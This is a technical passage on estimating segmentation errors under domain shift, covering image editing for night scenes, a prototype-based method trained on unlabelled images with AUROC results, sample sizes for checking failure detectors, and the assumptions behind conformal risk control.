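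Editing can also create confident errors. Jadon and colleagues warn that an editor may add or remove content, so they average the two predictions. If the editor paints clear pavement over a dark patch of road, the segmentation network may label that pavement with high confidence. Editing may reduce the uncertainty caused by darkness or snow, as Jadon and colleagues argue, but the network's probabilities for the edited image don't include the chance that the edit is wrong.

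Disagreement between the two predictions might reveal some of these errors, much as swapping image style did for Le and colleagues' brain scans. But on a night image, the original prediction may be so poor that the two disagree almost everywhere. Comparing several edits might be more useful, because invented details should vary between them. Either score would need testing on labelled night images, since the mIoU results don't measure how well uncertainty finds the remaining errors.

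### Learning from unlabelled target images

Unlabelled images from a new domain are often easy to collect, since a car or scanner records them in normal use. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* describes a method that uses these images to learn which pixels a network is likely to mislabel. The method assumes that a pixel's label is probably right if the network still assigns it after the image is cropped, resized and recoloured.

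The method represents each class by a prototype, the average feature of that class in the labelled source images. A pixel's certainty is its feature's cosine similarity to the nearest prototype. Training on the unlabelled images then repeats these steps:

1. Make two altered versions of an image, segment both, and find the share of pixels whose labels agree.
2. Set a threshold $\gamma$ so that the same share of pixels has a similarity above it. If 80% of the labels agree, the 20% of pixels with the lowest similarity count as uncertain.
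3. Train the network to agree more closely with itself on the certain pixels only.

The last step pulls the features of certain pixels towards their prototypes and leaves those of uncertain pixels further away. At test time, the network needs only one pass and flags every pixel whose similarity is below $\gamma$.

The researchers labelled more than 700 test images from London, the New Forest in southern England and the Scottish Highlands. They ordered these by increasing difference from Cityscapes, and the accuracy of an ordinary network trained on Cityscapes fell from 57% in London to 39% in Scotland. They repeated the tests with BDD as the labelled training set. The table gives AUROCs for predicting errors.

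| Labelled training data and method | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, top softmax probability | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 |
| Cityscapes, best method without target images | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| Cityscapes, with unlabelled target images | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |
| Cityscapes, with unlabelled London images first | – | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| BDD, top softmax probability | 0.825 | 0.819 | 0.810 |
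| BDD, best method without target images | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.866 |
| BDD, with unlabelled target images | 0.889 | 0.876 | 0.833 |
| BDD, with unlabelled London images first | – | 0.882 | 0.855 |

Unlabelled images helped a great deal when Cityscapes was the labelled data. The same training on Cityscapes images instead of target images gave AUROCs of only 0.793, 0.771 and 0.669, so most of the gain depends on training on images from the new domain. In Scotland, training on London images first turned a small gain into a large one. The researchers report a 10.7% gain for Scotland in their abstract, but this figure matches the comparison between the two versions of their own method. The gain over the best other method is 17%.

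Training on BDD instead of Cityscapes, which is smaller and less varied, raised the softmax AUROC in Scotland from 0.674 to 0.810 without any Scottish images. An ensemble trained on BDD reached 0.866, slightly above the new method. Where more varied labelled images are available, using them may be as effective as a special training method. The unlabelled images still brought a clear gain in London, and the new method is much faster than the alternatives, processing 183 images per second on a V100 graphics card, compared with 27 for an ensemble of five and 20 for eight dropout passes.

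Its training also sets a usable threshold, $\gamma$. A threshold chosen with 20 labelled target images did hardly better than $\gamma$, which requires no labelled target images. Using the best threshold from one location in another lowered the combined measure of precision and recall by less than 0.2%. However, each network tested across locations had already seen unlabelled images from at least one of the new locations.

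The gains were smaller on other target datasets. With Cityscapes as the source dataset, the new method beat the best alternative by 0.024 on KITTI, a German driving dataset, and by 0.034 on BDD. On WildDash, a network trained with the London and Scottish images had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.803 for the best alternative, so some of the benefit carries over to conditions absent from its training.

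The method's main weakness is that a network can be consistently wrong. If it labels a dark pavement "road" in both versions of an image, training pulls the pavement's features closer to the road prototype and makes the error harder to detect. This becomes more likely as accuracy falls, which may be why the intermediate step through London was needed for Scotland. The tests also counted all pixels of unknown classes, such as horses, as errors. The AUROCs therefore partly measure the detection of unknown objects and could differ in a test limited to known classes.

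### Checking a labelled sample

Without labels from the new domain, a team can't tell whether a remedy has improved its failure predictor or only changed the scores. The check itself is simple:

1. Draw a random sample of images from normal use in the new domain. Spread it over many journeys or patients, because neighbouring frames or slices tend to contain the same errors.
2. Have annotators label the sample without seeing the uncertainty scores.
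3. Calculate the error rate and AUROC, and the recall, false positive rate and lift at the current threshold.
4. If the AUROC is good enough, choose a new threshold on one part of the sample and test it on the rest. If it is close to 0.5, look for a different score or network, because no threshold will help much.
5. Repeat the check after a change of camera, scanner, software, season or patient population.

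The number of failures in the sample determines how precisely the check measures recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity. If a detector catches $r$ of the failures and the sample contains $m$ of them, an approximate 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{m}}$$

If a detector catches 80 of 100 failures, the margin of error on its detection rate is about plus or minus 8 percentage points. At a 5% failure rate, annotators have to label about 2,000 cases to find those 100 failures. The next table shows how quickly the number of labeled cases rises as the margin narrows.

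| Margin at 80% recall | Failures needed | Cases at a 5% failure rate | Cases at a 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 60 | 1,200 | 300 |
| ±8 points | 100 | 2,000 | 500 |
| ±5 points | 250 | 5,000 | 1,250 |

Checking a system that rarely fails therefore requires many labelled scans. These must include some unflagged scans, because labelling only the flagged ones, which contain most of the failures, measures precision but can't reveal failures that the detector missed. In the earlier example of a detector with 80% recall, only 1.3% of the unflagged outputs were wrong at a 5% error rate, but recall can't be checked without them. A hospital can label a larger share of flagged than unflagged scans, as long as the analysis weights the two groups by how common they are.

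When measuring recall on pixel errors, the number of images matters more than the number of pixels. If recall varies between night images with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 50 images give the mean recall to within about 6 points, even if each image contains a million wrong pixels.

### What conformal guarantees assume

Conformal methods use a labelled calibration sample to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. One version, conformal risk control, starts with a loss between 0 and 1 for each image, such as the share of its pixels that are both wrong and unflagged. This loss can only fall or stay the same as the rule flags more pixels. With $n$ calibration images and a mean loss of $\hat R(\lambda)$ at threshold $\lambda$, the method chooses the threshold that flags the fewest pixels while satisfying

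$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The expected loss on the next image is then at most $\alpha$. The term $1/(n+1)$ covers the case where the next image has the worst possible loss. For a limit of 5%, the mean calibration loss must be at most 4.5% with 199 images, at most 3.1% with 50, and zero with 19.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the next image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Day images followed by a night image violate this assumption, so a threshold calibrated on Cityscapes has no guarantee on Dark Zurich.

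Some conformal methods allow for a known shift by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the new domain. Computing the weights requires knowing how much more common each kind of image is in the new domain. The calibration set must also include every kind of image found there, so weighting can't make a set of daytime images represent the night. These methods also assume that the same image would have the same correct labels in both domains, which fails if two hospitals outline lesions by different conventions.

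Calibrating on a random sample from the new domain can restore the guarantee until conditions change again. The guarantee still covers only the average over images, so a 5% limit would allow an average loss of 1% on dry nights and 9% on wet ones if both are equally common.

The guarantee also doesn't make a poor score useful, because a rule can always meet the limit by flagging almost everything. DRN D-22 mislabels 66% of the pixels in Dark Zurich, so a rule would have to flag about 92% of these errors to leave at most 5% of all pixels both wrong and unflagged. Catching 81% of the errors in Some and Namboodiri's test meant flagging 69% of the correct pixels, so a threshold that met the limit would probably flag more than 80% of the image.
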